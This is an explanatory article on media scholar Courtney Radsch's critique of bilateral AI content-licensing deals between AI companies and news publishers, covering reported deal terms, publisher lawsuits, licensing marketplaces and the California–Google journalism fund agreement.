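# Courtney Radsch on AI licensing deals between tech firms and publishers

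## Who is Courtney Radsch, and what do AI companies buy from publishers?

Courtney Radsch is a journalist and media scholar who studies how the largest technology companies affect the news business. Much of her recent work concerns the contracts under which AI companies pay publishers for their articles. Most of these are bilateral deals, in which one AI company and one publisher agree on terms and usually keep them confidential. Radsch argues that such deals pay a few large outlets, leave out most of the press and strengthen the technology firms that already dominate. She wants AI companies to pay many more publishers, on terms that publishers negotiate as a group or that the law sets.

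Radsch came to AI licensing from press freedom work. She was a journalist in the United States and the Middle East, worked on freedom of expression in the Arab region for UNESCO, and led advocacy and communications at the Committee to Protect Journalists. She has a doctorate in international relations and wrote a 2016 book on cyberactivism and citizen journalism in Egypt. She became director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty in June 2023 (Open Markets Institute, *Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director*, 2023).

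She still runs the center, which became the Center for Media and Digital Governance in May 2026. Radsch explained the change in the Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now...*, writing that the threat in the early years was platforms that captured journalism's revenue and audience, and that it now extends to cloud computing, AI development and satellite communications. Most of her writing on AI licensing came out under the center's old name.

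The center's parent, the Open Markets Institute, is a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopoly in technology, farming, drugs and transport. Its team was a program at New America, another think tank, for eight years before going independent in September 2017. The staff publish research and journalism, testify to lawmakers, file briefs in court cases and join coalitions such as Freedom From Facebook. Radsch's case on AI deals is part of a larger campaign based on the premise that concentrated corporate power endangers democracy.

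The Open Markets Institute says it accepts no corporate sponsorship and is funded by foundations and individual donors. Its itemized list of large donors dates from August 2021. The list includes more than $1 million from the Knight Foundation, whose grant created Radsch's center, but four of the thirteen entries are anonymous, including one of the two largest, so outsiders cannot fully check the claim. The Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets* lists a newer grant of $300,000 over two years, awarded in October 2024. Radsch is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings, a larger think tank that takes money from Google and Microsoft and discloses it beneath her commentary on AI licensing.

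### Training and retrieval

A publisher can sell an AI company content for training and for retrieval. In training, the company feeds a model enormous amounts of text, and the model's internal settings are adjusted until it predicts that text well. The model can then write and answer questions without looking anything up. Because training requires so much text, a newspaper's archive is attractive to AI companies.

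Retrieval happens after training, each time somebody asks a question. Software searches for relevant documents and gives the model passages from them, which the model uses to write its answer, sometimes with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a chatbot report on a council vote held this morning, even though its training ended long before.

In her 2024 brief *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, Radsch notes that news sites made up nearly half of the 25 most represented sites in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text widely used for training. But she urges publishers not to focus only on training, because they would miss income from fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of good examples, and from retrieval. Retrieval can use older articles as well as fresh news. Miso.ai, a startup that runs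 an answer service on publishers' content, told Radsch that 80 percent of its answers drew on material more than 30 days old. A publisher can therefore earn money from its archive through both training and retrieval, and Radsch suggests charging different rates for different uses.

Both uses disrupt an older exchange between publishers and search engines. Search engines rely on crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and copy their pages. Publishers let Google's crawler in without charge because Google sent back referral traffic, meaning readers who arrive through a link. Radsch writes in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that within a decade those readers had become the main driver of publishers' revenue. Training a model on an article sends no readers back to it. Retrieval can, because an answer may include links, but a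 good answer also removes the reason to click. In 2024 Miso.ai put its own service's click-through rate, the percentage of displayed links that users click, at only 10 to 15 percent, even though the service displayed its sources more prominently than most chatbots did.

Radsch considers lost traffic far too narrow a basis for pricing a publisher's license. In the commentary for Brookings, she also rejects treating training and retrieval as separate markets, calling them "layers of the same value stack". A retrieval system is useless without a model that can read and write, and the companies built that model partly from articles they had not paid for. If they now pay only for retrieval, publishers receive nothing for their contribution to the model.

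This argument is more persuasive for the press as a whole than for any single newspaper. A model trained without any journalism would probably be worse, but one newspaper's archive is only a small part of a model's training data. The argument doesn't establish what that archive is worth, but the first publishers to sell still had to agree on a price.

### The first deals with OpenAI

The Associated Press, the American news agency, was the first to make a deal. On July 13, 2023, it agreed to license part of its text archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and to receive access to OpenAI's technology and expertise in return. The two organizations did not disclose the financial terms. The licensed archive went back to 1985, as O'Brien reported in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (2023). AP licensed its stories only for training. The two-year agreement did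 not let ChatGPT use them in its responses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pay to train its models on Business Insider and Politico* (2023).

There was no going rate. AP reportedly secured the right to reset its terms if another publisher got a better deal, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), an analysis from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Industry insiders told Radsch that AP had sold too cheaply and should have used its influence to win deals for the news organizations that work with it.

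Contracts began to cover retrieval five months later, when OpenAI signed with Axel Springer on December 13, 2023. Axel Springer is a Berlin company that owns *Bild* and *Welt* in Germany and Politico and Business Insider in the United States. The public terms are in OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). OpenAI could train its models on the publisher's content, and ChatGPT would give users summaries of selected articles, including paywalled ones, with attribution and links to the full text.

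The price of OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer is known only from anonymous sources, who disagree. On the day of the announcement, Cullen and Davalos's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, cited one person with direct knowledge who described a three-year deal worth tens of millions of euros. Six days later the *Financial Times* reported tens of millions of euros per year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement...* (2023). In that account, OpenAI would make a one-time payment for historical content and then regular payments for current articles, with more for popular ones. The two versions could differ by a factor of three. If Bloomberg had the length right and the term began at signing, the contract expires in December 2026.

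News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's publishing group, followed with its own OpenAI deal on May 22, 2024. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the titles covered, including *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times* and *The Sun* of London, and *The Australian*. OpenAI gained access to current and archived articles, which it may show in response to questions and use "to enhance its products". News Corp also promised to share journalistic expertise. The companies would not discuss the deal's length or value, according to the AP story *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp* in The Minnesota Star Tribune.

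The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in *OpenAI, WSJ Owner News Corp Strike Content Deal* that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to people familiar with it. That widely repeated figure would average more than $50 million a year, but it includes credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash, and the split is not public. A credit is worth its face value only to a publisher that would have bought the technology anyway.

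### Why some publishers signed and others sued

Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, presented the OpenAI contract as a chance to improve both journalism and its business model. He had been saying as much for months. "We want to be ahead of the curve," he told *Fortune* in the summer of 2023 (Confino, *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, 2023). He hoped AI would take over rewriting other outlets' stories so he could hire more investigative reporters and specialists, and he preferred to make such changes before the company was forced to. The deal was not exclusive, so he gave up little freedom by signing it, and Axel Springer announced a partnership with Microsoft the following April.

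Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company wanted to give its users "quality, real-time news content through our AI tools" and was committed to making sure publishers and creators benefit from AI and from "new revenue models". OpenAI may also have had a defensive motive. Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University professor whom O'Brien interviewed about the AP deal, saw the deal as a hedge, because a company with contracts would still have its licensed material if courts ruled against training on unlicensed text.

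News Corp chief executive Robert Thomson had said he would rather "woo" OpenAI than sue it, Press Gazette reported. He told employees the pact recognized "a premium for premium journalism". A paper without the *Journal*'s reputation can expect little from wooing OpenAI or from such a premium.

*The New York Times* instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, after licensing talks failed. Radsch infers that the two sides were too far apart on what the content was worth. Eight newspapers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital, including the *Chicago Tribune* and *The Denver Post*, sued in April 2024. Their complaints went beyond payment. They also accused the companies of using their trademarks without permission, removing copyright information and damaging their reputations by attributing invented answers to their reporting.

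Nine more regional publishers with ties to Alden's MediaNews Group sued OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025 for more than $10 billion. In their complaint, summarized in CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025), they allege that the two companies copied their work and thereby deprived them of traffic, advertising and subscriptions. The litigation has been slow. In July 2026 American news outlets were still asking for sanctions against OpenAI in the copyright dispute, according to Euronews' *US-Medien fordern Strafen für OpenAI im Urheberrechtsstreit* (2026).

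Some publishers both sue AI companies and sign deals with them. While its case against OpenAI went on, the *Times* licensed its content to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI and then settled for a commercial deal, as Tobitt reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026). Radsch pointed out in 2024 that licenses may help the plaintiffs, because a working market for news content makes it harder to defend unpaid copying as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some use of protected work without permission. Publishers are still making deals, and on December 3, 2026 OpenAI and the British magazine publisher Future extended their contract, according to the press release *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026). But most news publishers, the ones Radsch has in mind, can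 afford neither a lawsuit nor a formal deal, as CJR observed.

### Radsch's main texts on AI licensing

- Spring 2024: *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, the brief for the Open Markets Institute. Radsch calls individual contracts "largely undoable for all but the largest publishers" and asks for collective negotiation. She finds the first licensing marketplaces, services through which many publishers can sell to many AI companies, "nascent but promising".
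- October 2024: "AI Needs Us More Than We Need It", an article in the *Washington Monthly*. Models become useless without a steady supply of human work, Radsch argues, so journalists and other creators have more bargaining power than they realize. She proposes to fund their pay through a tax on AI companies, collective bargaining or both, according to the summary in the Open Markets Institute's *AI Needs Us More Than We Need It*.
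- April 2026: *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report with Karina Montoya, a colleague at the center. The two drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups, as described in the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating 'Content Cannibalization'*. Radsch is warier of marketplaces by now, because the technology firms whose AI products draw readers away from news sites have begun to build and control them.
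- May 2026: a white paper for the *Washington Monthly* on privately controlled marketplaces, in which Radsch (2026) examines Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large number of websites and can block or charge AI crawlers on their behalf. The Lumina Foundation supported the work.

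## Why does Radsch say separate deals favor large publishers and dominant tech firms?

Radsch argues that separate deals favor large publishers partly because each contract takes work to negotiate. Thousands of publishers have articles to sell and a growing number of companies want them, so separate negotiations between every pair would require an impossible number of contracts. Radsch said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that even OpenAI has only a couple of people arranging deals with publishers. The deals therefore go mostly to publishers with national or global names, which are also the ones most able to sue. In 2024, Radsch noted that Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, had acknowledged that AI companies do not prioritize smaller publishers.

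This selection makes commercial sense for training. The law professor Matthew Sag reasons that a training license is worth negotiating only with the owner of a very large collection, because one newspaper is such a small part of the training data. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School agrees that training licenses go largely to high-profile news sources and to companies that assemble large collections, such as Getty Images. But he expects retrieval to be different, according to The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, because a company that answers questions about current events may need licenses from all news sources. For example, if only one paper sent a reporter to a town's school board meeting, a chatbot can't report on the meeting without that paper. If Lemley is right, small publishers will gain bargaining power as retrieval grows, though they will still need an affordable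 way to sell licenses.

### Prices that sellers cannot compare

Publishers that do get an offer have little to compare it with, because they know only their own contract and the buyer knows what it has paid everyone else. They often can't see how frequently an AI company uses their articles either, so Radsch describes them in the Brookings commentary as "negotiating blind". David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told the Reuters Institute that a handful of very rich buyers can shape the market's standards, while publishers are too fragmented to influence them.

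Radsch could find only a rough benchmark in 2024. Reddit had sold Google access to its users' posts for $60 million, and Radsch divided that by Reddit's 50 million daily users to get 83 cents per user per year, though the correct figure is $1.20. She argued that journalism should be worth far more because it is more accurate, but she had no comparable price for a newspaper. OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year at the time.

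Leaks and company statements have since revealed some of the missing information. The table gives reported annual payments, most of them collected in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

| Publisher | AI company | Reported annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | about $50 million, partly in credits |
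| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | at least $16 million |
| Bennett, Coleman (*The Times of India*) | OpenAI | about $5 million |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | about $3 million |

None of these sellers is small, and a regional publisher could not tell from the list whether $500,000 would be a good offer. Other prices become public late or not at all. In November 2026, the website DaarDaar reported that the Belgian publisher Mediahuis had secretly made a €40 million deal with Google, according to White's *Pay Us for Our Content* (2026).

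### What large AI companies gain

Under many contracts, tech firms pay publishers partly in AI tools or technical help. Radsch compares this to the programs in which Google and Facebook trained newsrooms to use their products over the previous decade. Publishers came to depend on those products, and then the platforms turned away from news and fought laws that would have made them pay for it. Reddit's deal with Google also committed Reddit to using Google's AI cloud service. MediaJustice's *Media Capture Report* (2026) compares tech money to the cigarette advertising that made newspapers slow to cover the dangers of smoking in the 1960s.

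The cigarette comparison is a warning about what might happen to coverage, but the evidence from publishers' behavior in court is more mixed. USA Today Co. has deals with Meta and Apple and is suing OpenAI, and CNN has deals with Meta, Apple and Google and is suing Perplexity. Taking one AI company's money evidently doesn't stop a publisher from suing another. These lawsuits don't show whether a publisher would fight a company that pays it, which is the dependence Radsch worries about.

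Radsch also thinks separate deals hurt small AI developers. Microsoft and Google can afford to offer customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the legal costs if somebody sues over the AI's output. Small developers can't, so they need licensed material more. They also have a harder time buying it, because they can't employ teams to negotiate with hundreds of publishers as the large companies can.

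Two scholars outside Radsch's center reach similar conclusions. In ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), Christian Peukert argues that a company with richer data can attract more users, learn from them and extend its lead until challengers have too few users and too little data to catch up. Kristelia García warns in ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* that large firms can afford good data from publishers like *The New York Times* but startups can't.

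The history of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, supports Radsch's point about indemnity better than the idea that exclusive access to news decides which AI companies succeed. Anthropic became one of the leading AI companies without paying any news publisher, relying on fair use until it made a deal with the Associated Press in November 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. So news licenses have not been necessary so far for competing at the top. But Anthropic had enough money to take the legal risk, which a five-person startup does not.

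### Three tiers and a double bind

Radsch and Montoya's *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* places these arguments in an overview of the whole market. The research began about two years earlier, when the center first met the founders of TollBit and ProRata, two licensing startups. Besides conducting interviews, the center brought publishers, journalism support groups and startup founders together every couple of months. These conversations can show how participants see the market, but not what share of publishers get paid. Some of the participants also sell alternatives to bilateral deals and would benefit from a finding that such deals don't work.

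The study divides the market into three tiers. The top tier consists of bilateral deals. OpenAI had about 35 publishing partners and Perplexity about 20, according to Price's account of the study. The middle tier consists of intermediaries, which meter crawlers, charge them for access or split revenue based on whose articles an answer used. Their number grew from a handful in 2024 to more than a dozen by 2026. The bottom tier is the unpaid majority: local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and Indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English and individual journalists.

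Radsch calls this last group "effectively absent" from licensing, but she also told The Capitol Forum that thousands of publishers use the intermediaries, including a Danish collective that represents 99 percent of the country's publishers and had joined ProRata. Many of those must be small. However, Rob Kelly, who runs a newsletter and tracks AI licensing deals, said in September 2026 that as far as he knew ProRata's publishers had not yet received any payment, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are worst off, because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have and need more than the exposure that small ones mostly want.

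The intermediaries also take a cut. TollBit charges publishers nothing, while ProRata keeps 50 percent. Radsch regards even 30 percent as the kind of fee that app stores can charge because sellers have nowhere else to go. In *Adaptive partnerships in the AI data marketplace*, her prediction for 2025, she expected competition among startups to give publishers plenty of chances to experiment, but she now worries about who will own the marketplaces.

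Radsch calls the problem the publisher "double bind". AI answers reduce visits to news sites, which pushes publishers to look for licensing income, and the companies that provide those answers are building the marketplaces that sell the licenses. The clearest example is Microsoft, which runs the Bing search engine and the Copilot chatbot and opened its Publisher Content Marketplace with eight invited publishers. Microsoft can buy licenses there for its own AI products, so its marketplace has a ready-made customer, an advantage that an independent startup lacks. If Microsoft sets the marketplace's rules, it can influence the price it pays.

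Cloudflare fits the double bind less well. It is mainly an infrastructure company that handles about a fifth of internet traffic. In mid-2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a pilot marketplace where publishers can charge for each crawl. Cloudflare's business doesn't depend on answering readers' questions in place of a news site, so it is not selling a remedy for damage it caused. The danger is that publishers will depend on it to reach AI buyers. The Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI* calls Cloudflare's tools a potential turning point because they let publishers enforce a refusal to be crawled, but it also warns that they could create a new chokepoint.

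Enforcement matters because AI companies don't need to buy content they can take without paying. Most publishers state their wishes in robots.txt, a file used to tell crawlers to stay away from a site, but crawlers can ignore it. In the last quarter of 2025, 30 percent of AI bots' page requests went against such instructions, according to TollBit data in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Cloudflare says in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that publishers that took control of access gained leverage and got better deals. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this claim, but the explanation is plausible, at least for publishers that buyers already want.

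Google has far more influence over publishers' traffic than either company. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that Google supplied 84 percent of outside referrals to sites in TollBit's network in the second quarter of 2025, and it puts Bing's share of the search market at around 4 percent. A publisher can't easily block Google's crawler without losing search readers, so Google can get articles for its AI answers from publishers that would rather refuse. That power is serious, but it comes from search. Microsoft's marketplace better illustrates where the double bind could lead than how publishers lost their readers.

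### What the traffic figures can show

Some publishers hoped that a deal would bring readers as well as money. Radsch writes that publishers with deals at first had much higher click-through rates from AI products, but that this advantage had "essentially evaporated" by the end of 2025. In the TollBit figures the study uses, the rate for sites with deals fell from 8.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33 percent in the fourth. The rate for other sites fell from 0.8 percent to 0.27 percent, though Digiday shows that the 0.8 percent figure is from the second quarter.

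The advantage shrank from about eight percentage points to one. At the end of the year, a link to a site with a deal was still about five times as likely to get a click as a link to a site without one. Famous publishers might attract more clicks anyway, so the deals may not have caused even this difference. The data also cover only sites that use TollBit, a company that makes money from an alternative to free crawling.

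A lower click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer readers, because the rate also falls when AI products show more links. AI's share of referrals to TollBit's sites rose from 0.042 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.102 percent in the second and 0.12 percent in the second half of the year, according to TollBit (2026). The 0.04 percent that Radsch cites was about a year old when the study came out. Digiday reported that people clicked through from ChatGPT 17 percent more in the second quarter of 2026, according to the security company DataDome. AI's share is still tiny, and Radsch is right that AI referrals can't replace Google's.

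The study also compares how many pages AI companies crawl with how many readers they send back. Price gives the ratios as about 1,700 pages per visitor for OpenAI, 73,000 for Anthropic and 369 for Perplexity. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures probably come from Cloudflare, which published such ratios in the summer of 2025, including in *The crawl-to-click gap*. Cloudflare's ratios combine crawling for training, which can't send readers to publishers, with crawling for retrieval. A company that gathers a lot of training data and has a chatbot that seldom links to websites will have a very high ratio, however much it pays publishers.

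The results also depend heavily on who is measuring. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google now crawls 13 to 16 pages for every reader it sends. TollBit found that 100 Google crawls of its publishers' sites brought 312 readers in the second quarter of 2025, down from 454 a year earlier. Those estimates differ by a factor of at least 40. Both sources report that the exchange is getting worse for publishers, and that trend is more trustworthy than either ratio.

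The traffic figures show that a deal is a poor way to win back an audience, but they don't measure licensing income. People Inc., the American magazine publisher, described its contract with Meta as a flat fee for unlimited access, so it receives the same payment whether or not readers click.

### Who has signed by late 2026

Tech firms are still signing large deals with publishers. On November 30, 2026, Apple said it would pay publishers whose reporting appears in answers from Siri AI, its voice assistant. According to Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, the first group includes the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The same day, Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another multi-year contract, between Meta and Condé Nast, about a year after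 Meta signed its first seven. Google has recently added CNN and the British newspaper group Reach, and Microsoft has signed Australia's Nine Entertainment. Kelly's list had reached 99 deals by September, some with companies outside the news business, such as Yelp.

Apple's deals do include some local papers. Its announced partners include papers owned by USA Today Co., such as *The Arizona Republic*, *The Indianapolis Star* and *The Tennessean*, and Apple says it will add more regional publishers. One contract with a chain can bring in many local titles, but the chain decides how much of the money reaches each newsroom, and independent papers get nothing from it. When Scire asked Siri AI for news around Boston, it linked to the homepages of *The Boston Globe* and two local television stations, none of which was on Apple's list of partners.

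The market is growing in Britain too. The Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) cites a March 2026 forecast that the number of British publishers active in AI licensing would almost double within the year. More than 30 American local publishers, with 400 titles between them, have instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft, as Tobitt reported. Radsch thought only large publishers could afford to sue, but these publishers have managed it by suing together. They are suing because they have not been paid, and the lawsuit does not itself bring them income.

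### Does a large publisher's deal cost a small one anything?

A defender of bilateral deals could accept nearly everything above and still argue that the deals do no harm, since licensing an article to OpenAI does not use it up, and a small Ohio paper would have no more money if News Corp had refused to sign. Kelly regards licensing income as almost pure profit because licensing an existing article costs a publisher very little, and thinks News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI could exceed what most of its publications earn. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with significant contributions from Meta and Apple News. Such income can pay for a lot of journalism, and Radsch herself acknowledges "real sums of money flowing to real newsrooms".

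Radsch argues that separate deals disadvantage publishers that have yet to negotiate, because early contracts establish what AI companies pay for, how they calculate payment and what cut a middleman takes. She expects these practices to be hard to change once the industry treats them as normal. Publishers that accept today's terms as final may also give up larger copyright claims that courts have not yet decided. A small paper can be worse off even if it loses no payment it would otherwise have received, because the offer it eventually gets will follow a pattern set by others.

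This is slightly at odds with her complaint about secrecy, since an undisclosed price can't guide the next seller, though it can guide the buyer, who has seen every contract. The more serious problem is that terms have kept changing. AP's first contract with OpenAI covered only training, while Meta pays People Inc. a flat fee. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple will pay based on use, from a pool of money it has set aside. Most known contracts last two to five years, which gives publishers regular chances to ask for better terms.

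Buyers seem to be turning from training to retrieval. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but it is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent of deals. Radsch objects to contracts that pay for retrieval alone, and a small paper that first licenses its articles in 2027 may be offered no other kind.

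## Why did Radsch's center reject California's 2024 deal with Google?

For a year and a half, California lawmakers considered the California Journalism Preservation Act (CJPA), which would have required the largest online platforms to pay news outlets for using their content. Small publishers would have been paid without having to negotiate alone. In August 2024 the bill's author dropped it, and Google agreed instead to share the cost of a state fund for newsrooms. Radsch's center called the agreement a betrayal of the press.

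The agreement was a public funding arrangement and did not give Google a license to use publishers' articles for AI training or retrieval. It is part of Radsch's wider critique because she had hoped publishers would use the bill to bargain over AI, and because a dominant company again settled in private what it would pay.

### How the bill would have worked

The bill applied to platforms whose owners had more than $550 billion in annual sales or stock market value, or more than a billion monthly users worldwide, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June. Google and Meta were the main targets. The bill exempted companies that made at least half their revenue from their own devices, which would have excluded Apple.

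Each platform could either pay an annual lump sum, though lawmakers never settled the amount, or go to arbitration over what percentage of its California advertising revenue the publishers should get. The publishers would take part as a group, with one vote each, and propose a single percentage. If 60 days of mediation failed, both sides would submit final offers to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding.

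The rules for arbitrators favored publishers. In most cases the panel could not lower the payment on the grounds that a platform sent readers to news sites, which was Google's main argument for paying nothing. The panel would consider comparable contracts but allow for unequal bargaining power between the companies that signed them. The bill also barred platforms from retaliating against a publisher by refusing to crawl its site or ranking it lower.

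Under both options, publishers would divide the money according to how many journalists they employed. At least 1 percent would go to outlets that would otherwise get less than $25,000. Publishers with five or fewer employees could count every $40,000 they spent on freelancers as one journalist, up to four journalists. Recipients would have to spend at least 70 percent of the money on journalists and support staff, or 50 percent at the smallest outlets. If a publisher already had a contract with the platform for access to its content, that income would be subtracted from its share.

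The debate was mostly about search and social media, but the bill's wording might have covered some AI products. It defined access as acquiring, crawling or indexing content, and it counted digital assistants as platforms. However, arbitrators could award only a percentage of advertising revenue, so a chatbot company that sold no ads would have owed nothing through arbitration.

### Radsch's case for the bill

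In *Testimony to the California Senate Judiciary Committee*, Radsch (2023) argued that small publishers needed a bargaining law because they had no other way to get the platforms to negotiate. Her interviews with media leaders and journalists around the world showed that many small outlets lacked the legal help they needed, and that some had written to Google or Meta and received no reply. The law would create a forum where the two sides had to meet, which Radsch considered an overlooked benefit. She told the senators that publishers could also use the forum to negotiate with AI companies.

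Radsch rejected traffic as the measure of what publishers should be paid, as she later did with AI licenses. She cited economists who calculated that Google owed American publishers more than $10 billion a year, or 17.5 percent of its search revenue. Anya Schiffrin, a Columbia University professor who worked on such estimates, put the amount due to California publishers at $1.4 billion a year. These figures depend on a judgment about how to divide the value that a search engine and a news site create together. They are better understood as an opening demand in a negotiation than as a price Google would have paid.

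Radsch repeated the case in a January 2024 CalMatters commentary, *Journalism preservation bill gives California newsrooms much-needed leverage over Big Tech*. She expected the law to create hundreds of journalism jobs, as she believed a similar one had in Australia. She wrote that Google and Meta had tried to "buy off" news outlets with grants and fellowships, and that these small sums left journalists dependent on the companies they were supposed to cover. Seven months later, California agreed to a deal with Google that provided grants instead of the law she had supported.

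### What Google and California agreed to

Buffy Wicks, the Oakland Democrat who wrote the bill, announced the deal on August 21, 2024. She valued it at $242.5 million over five years, which most news reports rounded to $250 million. Ken Doctor, a news industry analyst who runs a local news company, explained the total in Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Deal reached in feud between California news outlets and Google* (2024) lists the annual payments to the news fund.

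| Part of the deal | Annual payments | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Google's payments to a news fund | $15 million, then $10 million a year | $55 million |
| The state's payments to the same fund | $30 million, then $10 million a year | $70 million |
| An "accelerator" to help organizations experiment with AI | $12.5 million | $62.5 million |
| Google's existing programs for newsrooms | at least $10 million | $55 million |
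| Total | | $242.5 million |

Only the first two lines, totaling $125 million, were new money for newsrooms, and taxpayers would provide 56 percent of it. Google's new contribution averaged $11 million a year, compared with the roughly $74 million a year it was paying under Canada's law.

News organizations gave different totals for Google's share, mainly because they disagreed about who would pay for the accelerator. The Markup's *California Tried To Make Google Pay News Outlets* (2024) put Google's share at $172 million, roughly everything in the table except the state's payments. The Associated Press counted $180 million, with $110 million for journalism and $70 million for AI, according to ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*. The Lever reported that Google would give the accelerator only $5 million a year, which would lower Google's share to $135 million. The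 *Los Angeles Times* listed $5 million for the accelerator in the first year and nothing after that.

Other tech companies were also supposed to contribute, with OpenAI providing technical services. Rebuild Local News, a coalition that lobbies for public support of local journalism, complained in *California Deal is a “Step Forward”* that nobody could tell how much of the accelerator's budget was cash. The $55 million is the best measure of what Google gave up to stop the bill, because its other grants were already going to newsrooms and the accelerator was only partly about journalism.

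### The center's objections

The center and the Open Markets Institute responded the next day with a joint, unsigned statement, *OMI Issues Comment on California-Google Deal That Replaces AB 886*. They called the deal "a shameful and dangerous betrayal" and said it gave the state and Google "a sort of joint custody" over California's journalists. A federal judge had ruled weeks earlier that Google was an illegal monopolist. They asked the legislature to reject the deal and pass the bill. Montoya then argued in Common Dreams that Google was the deal's "sole winner".

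The statement's main financial objection was that the deal amounted to a taxpayer subsidy that relieved the richest companies of an obligation. The figures support this, since the public would provide more than half of the new money for newsrooms under the deal, while the bill would have made the platforms pay all of it. Meta, the bill's other main target, had no stated payment.

The center also saw potential conflicts of interest in how the fund would distribute money. It gave no examples, but publishers' and journalists' associations were to fill the board, so they would oversee payments to their own members. One of them, Local Independent Online News (LION) Publishers, counted Google and Meta among its major funders. Rebuild Local News was less worried, because a formula based on the number of journalists would give officials little chance to reward or punish a newsroom, though this protection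 would last only as long as the fund kept the formula.

The third objection was that the deal no longer guaranteed publishers would spend the money on journalists. Paying by headcount gives publishers some reason to keep reporters, but Doctor expected payments of only $5,000 to $10,000 per full-time journalist. Losing that amount would hardly deter a publisher that wanted to save a salary.

Finally, the center said the deal did nothing to correct the imbalance of power between publishers and platforms, the objection closest to Radsch's argument about AI deals. The bill would have given publishers a vote on a joint offer, arbitrators who could impose a price, and protection from retaliation. The deal gave them none of these. It also set Google's payment without regard to how much journalism Google used, so the payment would stay the same even if Google's AI products came to rely more heavily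 on California reporting.

Unions also objected. Matt Pearce, president of the Media Guild of the West, which represents journalists in Southern California, said, "Google won, a monopoly won." The guild was particularly unhappy that an agreement meant to save reporting jobs included money for AI, which it feared would eliminate more of them.

### Could California have done better?

Wicks told the Associated Press that she saw no path forward for the bill and that the money was "better than zero". The bill had passed the Assembly in 2023 and was still advancing in the Senate, so the obstacle may have been Governor Gavin Newsom. He had promised not to raise taxes that year, and some of the deal's supporters thought he would see the bill as a tax on tech companies. Doctor wrote that Newsom had privately made clear what he would and wouldn't sign, but Newsom's spokesperson denied that he had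 taken a position. The center's advice to pass the bill anyway made sense only if Newsom might sign it or if a veto would have put useful pressure on him.

Google's opposition also seriously threatened the bill. Opponents called it a "link tax", and Google told lawmakers the bill would force platforms to pay publishers for sending them free traffic. In April 2024, Google removed links to California news sites from some users' search results as a test. A Google executive called the bill unconstitutional because it could compel platforms to show content they would then have to pay for, so a court fight was likely. Google spent $11 million on lobbying before the deal, according to *Newsom plans no new journalism funding despite $175 million funding deal* (2026).

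Small publishers had the most to lose if Google carried out its threat. Chris Krewson, who leads LION Publishers, pointed to Canada, where small outlets had lost readers and advertising after Meta blocked news rather than pay for it. His group, which had first opposed the bill, supported the deal. The California News Publishers Association, which had sponsored the bill, accepted the deal as a first step but wanted more from the tech companies, as Editor and Publisher's *California News Publishers see public-private partnership as a start* (2024) shows.

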